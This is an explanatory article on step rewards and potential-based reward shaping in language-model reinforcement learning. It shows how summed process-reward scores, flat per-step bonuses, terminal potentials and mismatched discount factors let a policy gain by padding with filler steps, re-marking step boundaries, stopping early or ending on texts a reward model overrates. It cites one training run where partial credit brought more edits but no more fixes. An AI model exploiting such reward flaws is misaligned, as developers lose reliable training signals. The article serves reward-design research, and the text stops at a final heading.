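# Step rewards and response length: how language models can gain by padding, splitting steps or stopping early

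## What are step rewards, and why does it matter that the model decides when to stop?

A step reward is a score that a training procedure gives a language model for one intermediate step of its response, such as a single line of a mathematical solution. Developers use step rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces responses, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. A long solution that goes wrong in its last line still contains a good deal of sound work, which step rewards can recognise and a single mark of "wrong" at the end cannot. But the model determines how many steps its response has, so rewarding each step can end up rewarding length. Training may then favour padding, which means adding steps that don't help solve the problem. If the step rewards are negative, training may instead favour responses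 that stop before the problem is solved.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of choices. The learner, or *agent*, starts in some *state*, takes an *action*, then moves to a new state and receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, such as a game of chess.

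The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode. Often a *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every time step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The return is undiscounted when γ = 1, so the same reward adds 1 at any step. The part of the sum from a given step onward is the *return-to-go*. Many algorithms use it to evaluate actions, since an action can't change earlier rewards. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

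Language-model training mostly adjusts the policy directly. A common method samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts a *baseline*, often the group's average return, from each response's return. It then makes the responses above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. If longer responses have returns above the baseline, the next version of the model writes longer responses, whether or not the model intends to.

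### Text generation as a decision process

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives the standard way to apply these concepts to text. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, and adding it to the old state gives the new one. The policy is the language model itself, and it is the only source of randomness. An episode is one response. It ends when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token or when the response is cut off at a maximum length (truncation). For step rewards, it is often easier to treat each action as adding a whole step, such as a line or a paragraph, so that a response consists of T steps.

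The end-of-sequence token is an entry in the model's vocabulary like any other. Stopping is therefore an action, and the policy gives it some probability at every point in the response. In classic reinforcement learning, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the environment ends the episode when the agent reaches its goal, fails, or uses up a fixed budget of steps. For text, the length "emerges from the model's own policy", and they call this a design challenge that classic problems lack. This slightly overstates the difference, because a robot in a maze can also prolong its episode by taking extra steps. But the robot can end the episode only by getting out, whereas a language model can end a response at any token, whether or not it has solved the problem.

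### Outcome rewards, step rewards and process reward models

An *outcome reward* depends on whether the final answer is right, and every reward before the end is zero. In mathematics, a program can compare the answer with a known one, and in coding, it can run a set of tests. This reward is simple to specify and has few ways to be exploited, but it doesn't show where a response went wrong. If every sampled response to a hard problem fails, every return is zero, no response scores above the baseline, and the responses provide no training signal.

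Step rewards fill that gap. A simple rule can supply them, for example by rewarding each intermediate test that a program passes. More often they come from a *process reward model* (PRM), a second model that reads a solution and scores each step, usually between 0 and 1. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the score of step i as a function of the problem, the steps before it and the step itself. Developers train a PRM on solutions with a label on every step. Human annotators labeled PRM800K, an early large dataset of this kind. A cheaper method is to have a model complete the solution many times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer.

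Liu and colleagues divide these labels into two kinds. Labels of *correctness* record whether a step is valid in itself, while labels of *value* estimate how much the step can be expected to contribute to a right final answer. The completion method produces value labels, in the form of a probability of success from that point on. A step that accurately restates the question deserves full marks for correctness, but it leaves the chance of success about where it was, so its value score is roughly the same as the previous step's. Unless the solution was already hopeless, the useless step gets some reward under either kind of label, which matters when a training procedure adds scores together.

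Text has no built-in steps, so someone has to decide where each one ends. The simplest conventions end a step at a line break or a blank line. Others have the model wrap each step in a pair of tags, or apply a rule such as one step per call to an outside tool. Liu and colleagues list the definition of a step among the open difficulties of PRM training, because models write in such varied styles. Among the systems they review, TVM assigns a value to every token, CFPRM and HRM merge neighbouring steps, and ASPRM draws the boundaries according to the model's confidence. The model writes the line breaks and tags itself, so where they mark the steps, it controls how many steps a given piece of reasoning counts as, in addition to when the response ends.

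Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1. This works mathematically because a response has finite length, so the sum of rewards stays finite. Under a pure outcome reward, it also makes a right answer worth the same after fifty tokens as after five thousand. A smaller γ would multiply the final reward by γ once for each token of delay. At γ = 0.999, a right answer that arrives with the thousandth token would count for about 0.37, and training would favour short responses even if nobody intended it to. So γ = 1 is neutral about length when the only reward comes at the end, but not when the sum includes step rewards.

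### What a constant per step does

The simplest step reward is a constant c, given for every step regardless of its content. With γ = 1, a response of T steps receives c·T in addition to its outcome reward. If the task fixes T at 10, every response gains 10c and the baseline also rises by 10c, so the constant doesn't change the differences that training uses.

When the model picks T, the same constant can reorder everything. Let a right answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0, and compare four responses to the same problem:

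| Response | c = 0 | c = +0.1 | c = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 5 steps | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, 15 steps | 1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 30 steps | 0.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Wrong, 1 step | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With a bonus of 0.1 per step, the long wrong response scores highest of the four, while with a penalty of 0.1 per step the short right one does, as it should. But if a problem takes at least fifteen steps to solve, the penalty makes it better to write one line and give up, which scores −0.1, than to solve the problem, which scores at most −0.5.

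If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each step earns c, a way of answering that succeeds with probability p and takes T steps on average has an expected return of p + cT. Each extra step therefore adds as much to the expected return as raising p by c. At c = 0.02, ten steps of filler make up for a drop of 20 percentage points in the chance of being right.

Making c small helps, because no wrong response can outscore a right one if c times the maximum length is less than 1. But longer responses still get higher returns than equally correct shorter ones. If the two right answers in the table, with five and fifteen steps, form their own group, their returns under c = 0.1 are 1.5 and 2.5. The average is 2.0, so training pushes the model towards the longer one. A smaller c shrinks this gap but does not remove it, and some algorithms rescale differences within a group, which enlarges it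 again. On a problem that the model cannot yet solve, the responses' returns differ only because of length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a model to fix software bugs, describes a similar outcome. Partial credit gave the run a training signal where every attempt had scored zero, but the model produced more edits and test runs without producing more repairs.

Real step rewards vary, but the same arithmetic applies. The sum of a PRM's scores equals their average times T, and no step lowers the sum because the scores lie between 0 and 1. Ten careful steps that average 0.9 total 9, while twenty sloppier steps that average 0.6 total 12. An outcome reward of 1 for the right answer is small compared with these totals.

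*RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, shows that adding a constant c to every reward does not affect an agent's choices in tasks that never end and have γ below 1. The constant adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the value of every state, so the differences in value between states stay the same. This argument requires the constant to be added at every step forever, so it fails when the agent can end the episode.

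Sometimes the designer wants the reward to depend on length. In another textbook exercise, a robot is rewarded only for escaping from a maze, and it doesn't get any better at escaping. With no discounting (γ = 1), it receives the same reward whether it escapes at once or after hours of wandering. *Exercise Solutions*, an online answer key, suggests discounting or a penalty of 0.01 per time step, either of which gives a quick escape a higher return than a slow one. The penalty works for the robot because it can stop the penalty only by escaping. A language model under the same penalty could also stop it without finishing the task, by emitting the end-of-sequence token.

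### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Rewards for intermediate progress caused trouble long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. On one half of each circle it was heading for the goal and collected reward; the other half cost it nothing. (Later retellings sometimes move the circles to the neighbourhood of the goal, which makes a better story but is not what the two researchers reported.)

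*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university slides (Klassen, 2016), gives a numerical example. An agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back again leaves the agent where it started with 1 more point. Without discounting, a little over a hundred such rounds earn more than the goal does, and nothing prevents the agent from repeating the round a thousand times.

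In the soccer case, a designer rewarded a robot for touching the ball, presumably because good players touch it often, and the robot learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) retell this example in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* and credit it to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). The 1999 paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" of this sort to a common cause and proved which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged whatever the task. The bicycle's bonus fails this test because the agent gains reward for moving toward the goal but loses none for moving away.

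Both agents gain reward by returning to a state they have already been in. The bicycle comes back to the same spot facing the same way, and a reward that depends only on position and movement is the same on the hundredth lap as on the first. A language model can't return to an earlier state within a response, because every token it writes makes the prefix longer. It can write "let me check that again" twenty times, but each time the prefix contains all the earlier repetitions. The model gains by lengthening the response, so the length limit caps its gain, whereas the bicycle's gain has no limit. A PRM that reads the whole prefix also has the evidence, in principle, to detect that the twentieth check adds nothing to the nineteenth.

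Yang and colleagues note that some newer systems save space by replacing old text with a summary or erasing intermediate reasoning. A model given only the condensed version could in principle return to an earlier state. Usually, though, the text only grows, and what matters is how the rewards add up by the end of the response.

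## When does an added reward leave the best policy unchanged?

An added reward is harmless if it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, because a common shift can't change which policy comes first. Ng, Harada and Russell found a general way to build such rewards. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. In a maze, the potential might be minus the distance to the exit. For a half-written solution, it might be a PRM's estimate of the chance that the final answer will be right. Every move from s to a next state s′ then earns an extra

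F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. The name for this is *potential-based shaping*. With γ = 1, a move to a more promising state earns a bonus and the reverse move costs exactly as much, a charge that the bicycle's reward lacked.

### The two halves of the theorem

The theorem has a sufficient half and a necessary half. The sufficient half is that if the added reward has the form above, the task has the same best policies with the added reward as without it. This is called policy invariance, and it holds for any choice of Φ, though a poorly chosen Φ may slow learning.

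The necessary half concerns all other added rewards. Apart from harmless rescalings, these "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task, according to the paper's abstract. For any bonus that isn't a difference of potentials, one can therefore construct a task in which the bonus makes a worse policy score highest. The same bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a constant reward per step doesn't change the best policy when all episodes have the same length. The necessary half means only that other forms have no guarantee that holds for every possible way in which actions might lead from state to state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns against reading it as a rule that all useful shaping must come from potentials. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022)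 strengthens this half by proving, under certain conditions, that the potential form is still the only safe one when the designer already knows that some moves are impossible.

The sufficiency result is older than the 1999 paper. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes updated in 2025, traces a similar result to Porteus (1975), who called it the transformation method.

For undiscounted tasks, the theorem needs two assumptions about how episodes end, which Klassen sets out. There must be one *absorbing* state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no further reward. Every policy must also reach that state eventually, from any starting point. A language model meets the second assumption, since the length limit ends any response that the model doesn't end itself. Whether it meets the first is less clear, because responses end as many different finished texts. The guarantee depends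 on whether the designer treats all of these texts as one end state with one potential or lets each keep its own potential.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Take an episode of three steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the shaping rewards are:

- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Step 1 adds γΦ(s₁) and step 2 subtracts it. Step 2 adds γ²Φ(s₂) and step 3 subtracts it. What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The same thing happens for any number of steps T:

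Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], for t from 0 to T − 1

= [γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γ^T·Φ(s_T)] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + … + γ^(T−1)·Φ(s_(T−1))]

= γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Suppose a PRM estimates the chance of a right answer at 0.3 before the model has written anything, then at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 after the first three steps. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4, which add up to 0.5, the last estimate minus the first (0.8 − 0.3). If the model then writes twenty more steps that leave the estimate at 0.8, the sum is still 0.5.

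The same cancellation fixes the problem on Klassen's track, where a bonus of 3 for each forward move let an agent gain points by moving back and forth. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the track keep that bonus and add a penalty of 3 for each backward move. Every move also loses 1 point, so a forward move gains 2 and a backward move loses 4. A trip there and back loses 2 points, the same as without shaping. Individual moves around a loop can still earn a positive reward, as Bahrpeyma points out, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

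One of the two remaining terms, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every policy because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. All responses to one prompt start from that prompt, so they share the same −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's average return removes it. The other term, γ^T·Φ(s_T), approaches zero as T grows in a task that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, it stays in the return, and its size depends on where the agent stops.

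A second proof works with the value of single actions instead of whole episodes. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and on the right add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

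Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ as the value. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. Without discounting, the end state needs separate treatment, and the corollary in Klassen's account sets its potential to zero.

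The same identity holds for any fixed policy, not only the best one. A policy within 1 point of the best return in the shaped task is therefore also within 1 point of the best return in the original task. This matters in practice because no training run reaches the true optimum. *Reward Shaping* adds that the *advantage*, the gap between the value of an action and the value of the state, doesn't change either, because shaping lowers both values by Φ(s).

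### Any step reward on text has the required form

In a maze, the formula F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) rules out some bonuses, because two routes to the same square could collect different amounts, and then no single number for that square would account for both. Jenner and colleagues compare potential shaping to a conservative force field in physics, in which moving between two points takes the same energy along every path. For finite episodes, their condition requires any two paths with the same start, end and length to collect the same total bonus.

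For text, every step reward can be written as a difference of potentials and so meets this condition. A state is everything written so far, so only one path leads to it. With γ = 1, we can therefore define the potential of a prefix as the sum of the step rewards collected along that path. The difference between the potentials of two successive prefixes is then the latest step reward. (With γ below 1, a slightly different definition works.) For example, a flat bonus of c per step is the difference of potentials for Φ = c × (number of steps so far). Adding up a PRM's scores is also potential-based shaping, with the running total as the potential.

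Yet both of these rewards favor longer responses because of the leftover term, which for the flat bonus is c·T, the entire extra reward. So for a language model, the form of the added reward rules out nothing, and any protection must come entirely from how the reward treats the end of the response.

### Two goals and three conventions

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of the damage the leftover term can do. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to goal g₁ and another to goal g₂, and either goal ends the episode. Goal g₁ has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, while g₂ has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, g₂ is the better choice.

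With shaping, entering g₁ earns 1000γ, while entering g₂ earns 100 + 10γ, so g₁ earns more for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 1, the rewards are 1000 and 110. Lowering γ doesn't fix the problem, because for any fixed γ above zero a designer could pick potentials that reverse the choice again. These potentials are chosen to cause the failure, but a learned potential can have the same kind of flaw, for example when a PRM scores a confident wrong answer higher than a clumsy right one.

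In the slides that accompany the paper, Grześ compares three conventions for the goal. His doctoral thesis proposed giving no shaping reward on the move into the goal. The 1999 paper, as he reads it, requires the shaping reward to be zero after the goal. In 2017 he proposed setting the potential to zero at the goal itself.

Setting the added reward to zero after the goal doesn't change the example, because the agent takes no actions there and has already collected the 1000γ on the way in. With γ below 1, continuing the added reward after the goal would have solved the problem. If the agent stayed in the goal forever, it would receive γΦ(goal) − Φ(goal) at each further step. Discounted, these negative rewards add up to −γ^T·Φ(goal), which exactly cancels the leftover. But training ends the episode at the goal, so the agent never receives them.

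Giving no added reward on the move into the goal fixes the example, since entering g₁ now earns 0 and entering g₂ earns 100. Grześ notes that the problem returns when the states just before the goals have potentials similar to the goals'. Suppose one extra state comes before each goal, with a potential of 1000 before g₁ and 10 before g₂. The agent collects 1000 when it enters the state before g₁, and it keeps that reward because the last move adds nothing. In general, this convention turns the leftover into γ^(T−1)·Φ(s_(T−1)), the potential one step before the end, so an agent still gains by stopping from a high-potential state.

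When the goal has zero potential, the shaping reward for the last move is γ·0 − Φ(s_(T−1)), which subtracts the potential the agent had built up. The table gives the total rewards for both versions of the example at γ = 1, with the route to g₁ first in each pair.

| Convention | Original example (g₁ / g₂) | Extra state before each goal (g₁ / g₂) |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping at all | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
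| No shaping reward after the goal | 1000 / 110 | 1000 / 110 |
| No shaping reward on the move into the goal | 0 / 100 | 1000 / 110 |
| Zero potential at the goal | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition removes the potential added by the one before it, but no transition follows the last one to remove its potential. The final step imposes a large penalty if the potentials rose during the episode and gives reward back if they fell. *Reward Shaping* expresses this differently, leaving the final potential unchanged and subtracting it in a separate correction at the last step.

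For a language model, zero terminal potential means that the added reward at the end-of-sequence token subtracts the potential the response has reached. A response with a PRM estimate of 0.8 loses 0.8 when it ends, and only the outcome reward can make up for it. The potential must be zero in whatever state the episode stops, including when a length limit cuts the response off. The same prefix keeps its usual potential in a response that continues past it.

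Grześ says that the 1999 paper did not consider the potential of the goal states. That seems a little harsh, given the zero in the corollary that Klassen presents. With a single absorbing state, every episode also ends at the same potential, which rules out the problem in the example. The problem occurs when a task has several possible endings, each with its own potential, as is normal for text.

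### Which terminal potentials are safe?

Grześ calls zero potential at the goal "what is necessary". Bahrpeyma requires only that the leftover term not depend on the agent's actions, and describes zero potential as a standard convention that is sufficient for this, though a summary table in the same paper lists it as a requirement. The two conditions give different answers in simple cases, and there the weaker one, Bahrpeyma's, is correct.

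If γ = 1 and every possible ending has the same potential C, the shaping rewards add up to C − Φ(s₀) for every response, regardless of its correctness or length. In Klassen's repaired track, for example, the goal's potential of 9 does no harm. Grześ derives this result later in his paper by writing the undiscounted task as a linear program, a standard optimisation problem whose variables here count how often the agent takes each action in each state. The shaping rewards cancel except for the potentials of the goals, weighted by how often the agent reaches each one. Those weights add up to 1, so if all the goals share a potential C, the weighted sum is C whatever the agent does.

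His requirement that the constant be zero makes more sense as a single rule for all cases. When γ is below 1, the leftover term γ^T·C depends on the response length T, so zero is the only value of C guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when responses differ in length.

Even the weaker condition is stricter than it has to be. Suppose the only reward in the task is an outcome reward R, and let the terminal potential be k·R for some positive k. The leftover now depends very much on what the model does. But with γ = 1 the whole return is

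R + k·R − Φ(s₀) = (1 + k)·R − Φ(s₀)

This is the original return multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In effect, it combines the two changes that the 1999 theorem allows, rescaling the reward and adding a difference of potentials. This argument applies only when R is the only reward. If the task also subtracts 0.01 per step, multiplying R by 1 + k makes a right answer worth more relative to saving steps, and the best policy may change.

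A designer who uses a PRM as the potential could therefore replace its last score with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the guarantee would hold. If the PRM's own last score is kept, a less accurate policy can win by ending with texts that the PRM scores higher. Suppose one policy is right 60% of the time and ends with an average score of 0.5, while another is right 50% of the time and ends with an average score of 0.9. Leaving out the −Φ(s₀) they share, their expected returns are 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4.

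At γ = 1, the best policy stays the same if the terminal potential is zero, any constant shared by all endings, or a positive multiple of the outcome reward. This isn't guaranteed if the potential varies between equally correct endings. Forbes and colleagues call the leftover term implicitly action-dependent because the agent's actions determine which final state it reaches, even though the formula contains no action.

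### Giving up the guarantee on purpose

Some researchers deliberately keep terminal potentials non-zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) considers tasks in which the agent earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. With zero terminal potential, every attempt that misses the goal has the same return, −Φ(s₀), so the agent can't learn from the returns which failures came close. The same objection applies when training compares only the whole returns of a group of wrong responses to a hard problem. Zero terminal potential then removes the signal that step rewards were meant to supply.

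Cipollone and colleagues first solve a simplified version of the task. In a building, for example, it might have one state per room instead of one per position. The best achievable value of each room then becomes the potential of every position inside it. Since the final position keeps its potential, an attempt that ends in a promising room gets a higher return than one that ends in a remote corner. They call the resulting task "biased" because its best policy may not be the best one for the original task.

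To recover the best policy for the original task, Cipollone and colleagues train two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The other learns from those actions with the original reward and provides the final policy. They prove that this second learner converges to the best policy for the original task, and in their experiments the method needed considerably less experience to learn. The proof requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn the best policy from actions that another policy chose, as long as that other policy has some chance of trying every action in every state. The common method for language models compares responses that the current model has just written, so the two-learner arrangement doesn't carry over to it without changes.

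A different compromise is to start training with a bonus that could change the best policy, then phase it out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one such algorithm, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping by Behboudian and colleagues, which shrinks the bonus to zero by the end of training so that the final objective is the original one. The method relies on the last part of training to undo any bad behavior the bonus produced.

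### Potentials that depend on time, history or actions

The terms cancel as long as the potential added when the agent arrives in a state equals the potential subtracted when it leaves, so a state's potential can differ from one visit to the next. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) used this to extend the theorem to potentials that change over time, with F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) observes that setting the terminal potential to zero is an example, since a state then has its normal potential at every time except the last step of an episode, when its potential is zero.

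Potentials that depend on the whole history also leave the best policy unchanged, for the same reason. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses them to reward an agent for passing a series of subgoals, with F = γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ), where hₜ is the list of states visited so far. Making that list part of the state and applying the original theorem gives the same result. For text, the state doesn't need to be extended because the prefix already contains the history.

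The matching condition can fail when a developer retrains the PRM mid-run. Bahrpeyma discusses stored experience in which the value for leaving a state comes from an old version of the potential and the value for arriving comes from a newer one. Suppose the newer PRM scores every prefix 0.2 higher. Each intermediate prefix then adds 0.2 more on arrival than the next step subtracts, so the shaping gives a bonus for every extra step. Scoring the whole response with one version of the PRM avoids this.

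Potentials that depend on actions need more care. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) let the designer assign a potential to each state-action pair, so that it can recommend particular actions. The shaping reward becomes F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The intermediate terms still cancel, but the remaining initial term is now −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action and so can affect which policy is best.

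Suppose action A is worth 5 and action B is worth 4, and the designer recommends A by giving it a potential of 3, against 0 for B. In the shaped task their values become 2 and 4, so an agent that picks the higher value chooses B despite the recommendation. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) corrects this by having the agent choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which adds the potential back and restores the values to 5 and 4. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to turn any added reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that Behboudian and colleagues later showed this conversion can change the best policy.

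The correction suits an agent that stores a value for each action and picks the action with the largest value. Language-model training usually stores no such values. But text rarely needs potentials of this kind, because the prefix after a step contains the step. A PRM's score for step i can therefore serve as the potential of the prefix that ends with step i.

The prompt still needs a potential, and a PRM that scores only steps doesn't provide one. Suppose a developer rewards each step from the second onward with the difference between its score and the previous step's, and sets the terminal potential to zero. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards then add up to minus the first step's score, so training favours responses whose first step scores low. The developer can remove this incentive by giving the prompt any fixed potential, even zero, and rewarding the first step for the change from it.

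## What does discounting change when responses differ in length?

Giving every ending the same potential C is safe when γ = 1 but not when γ < 1, because the leftover term γ^T·C then depends on the number of steps T. The model can change this term by writing more or fewer steps.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and there are two routes to an answer. One takes 2 steps and ends in a reward of 1, and the other takes 5 steps and ends in a reward of 2.

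| | 2 steps, reward 1 | 5 steps, reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.31 |
| Leftover potential with C = 5 | 0.9² × 5 = 4.05 | 0.9⁵ × 5 = 2.95 |
| Total, leaving out the shared −Φ(s₀) | 4.95 | 4.26 |

The long route is better without shaping but worse with it, as it would be for any C above about 1.9. Discounting shrinks the constant more over a long response, so a positive constant favours short responses and a negative one favours long ones. If both routes ended in a reward of 1, the short one would be better without shaping (0.90 against 0.66), but the long one would be better with C = −5 (−2.30 against −3.15).

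A flat bonus per step is a case of this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that potential is −10 in every state, including the last, and a negative terminal potential favours longer responses. Setting only the terminal potential to zero removes this preference. The final step then earns 10 instead of 0.1, which equals the discounted value of an endless stream of bonuses from that point, so the model gains nothing by continuing.

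*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* describes the leftover term as independent of the agent's actions when a task has one fixed end state. This is true if γ = 1 or the shaping rewards continue forever after the end, but not if γ is below 1 and training stops at the end state, as the two routes show.

A terminal potential of k·R, a positive multiple of the outcome reward, stays safe under discounting. If R is the only reward and arrives on the last step, the return is

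γ^(T−1)·R + γ^T·k·R = (1 + γk)·γ^(T−1)·R

plus the shared −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Bahrpeyma describes another solution, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation, which divides the terminal potential by γ^T so that the discounting cancels. For a 1,000-token response at γ = 0.99, this makes the terminal potential about 23,000 times larger. A reward of that size on the last token would probably be hard to train on.

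### When shaping and training use different discount factors

The γ in the shaping formula has to be the γ that training uses. Write γ_F for the factor in the shaping reward and γ for the factor in training, and set the terminal potential to zero. Each intermediate state sₜ adds γ_F·Φ(sₜ) on arrival, which training discounts by γ^(t−1), and subtracts Φ(sₜ) on departure, which training discounts by γ^t. The total is

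−Φ(s₀) + (γ_F − γ)·[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2)·Φ(s_(T−1))]

If the factors match, only −Φ(s₀) remains.

Now suppose a designer copies the formula from a textbook with γ_F = 0.99 into a framework that doesn't discount. With γ = 1, the total becomes

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ_F)·[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_(T−1))]

If the potentials are positive, this penalizes every extra step. A response of 100 steps that stays at a potential of 0.8 has 99 intermediate states, so it loses 0.01 × 0.8 × 99, or about 0.79, which is most of an outcome reward of 1. At 127 steps the penalty exceeds 1, and a correct response scores lower than a wrong one with a single step. The penalty is also larger for more promising responses, since a prefix with a potential of 0.1 loses only an eighth as much per step as one with a potential of 0.8. With negative potentials, such as minus the distance to a goal, every extra step adds a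 bonus instead.

The opposite mismatch arises if the designer rewards each step with the plain change in a PRM's score, so that γ_F = 1, while training discounts. The total is then

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)·[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2)·Φ(s_(T−1))]

which pays the model for staying in high-potential states. At γ = 0.99, 100 steps at a potential of 0.8 earn about 0.50, and no number of further steps can raise this above 0.8.

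Whether filler raises the expected return depends on how accurate the PRM is. A filler step just before the end adds (1 − γ)·γ^(T−1)·Φ, but it also delays the outcome reward, which lowers the return by (1 − γ)·γ^(T−1)·R. The model therefore gains whenever the potential Φ is higher than the outcome reward it can expect. If the PRM's estimate is exactly right, the two effects cancel. If the estimate is 0.8 and the true chance of success is 0.6, each filler step raises the expected return.

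Even when the two discount factors match, a step that raises the potential can receive a negative shaping reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with positive potentials, this happens when the increase is smaller than Φ(s)·(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 0.8 to 0.805 receives about −0.003. If the terminal potential is zero, these small penalties don't change the best policy, but they may mislead the model early in training.

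### Discounting per token or per step

The designer decides what counts as a time step for discounting. *Turn-PPO* (2025), a method for training agents that use tools, compares using a token as the time step with using a whole turn, meaning everything the model writes before the next tool result or user message. For a response made of reasoning steps, the choice is between tokens and steps. The table gives the fraction of an outcome reward that remains after discounting when the same 1,000-token solution is divided into steps in different ways.

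| Discounting | 10 steps of 100 tokens | 50 steps of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per token | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 per step | 0.91 | 0.61 |

A per-token discount depends only on how much text comes before the reward. A per-step discount also depends on where the step boundaries are, so a model that marks its own steps can raise its return by merging steps without changing the content.

Mixing per-token and per-step discounts brings back the mismatch. At 0.99 per token, the discount across a 20-token step is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Calculating one shaping reward per step with γ_F = 0.99 therefore discounts too little, which rewards the model for staying in high-potential states. One remedy is to give every token the latest completed step's score as its potential and apply the shaping formula at each token.

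Methods for multi-turn agents differ in whether they discount per token, per turn or both. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) places each turn's reward on the turn's last token and discounts per token. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts per turn, on the grounds that turn-level rewards alone ignore the order of turns and that discounting is traditional in reinforcement learning. *VAGEN* (2025) and *VETTA* (2026) use separate discount factors for turns and tokens. *VAGEN* first estimates how good each turn was, then works backwards through that turn's tokens with the token-level factor. *VETTA* uses the turn-level estimate to set the overall credit for a response and the token-level estimate to distribute credit within it.

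Many of these methods use *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which has a second factor, λ, that is easy to confuse with γ. GAE compares the rewards with the predictions of a learned value function and multiplies the weight on each successive prediction error by γλ. With γ = 1 and λ below 1, the weight on later errors still shrinks. But λ affects only how the algorithm estimates the advantage, and accurate value predictions make up for the shrinkage, whereas γ changes which responses have the highest return. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this decay occurs at every token the model generates but at none from the environment, so a 5,000-token tool result causes no decay.

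### Does discounting stop farming?

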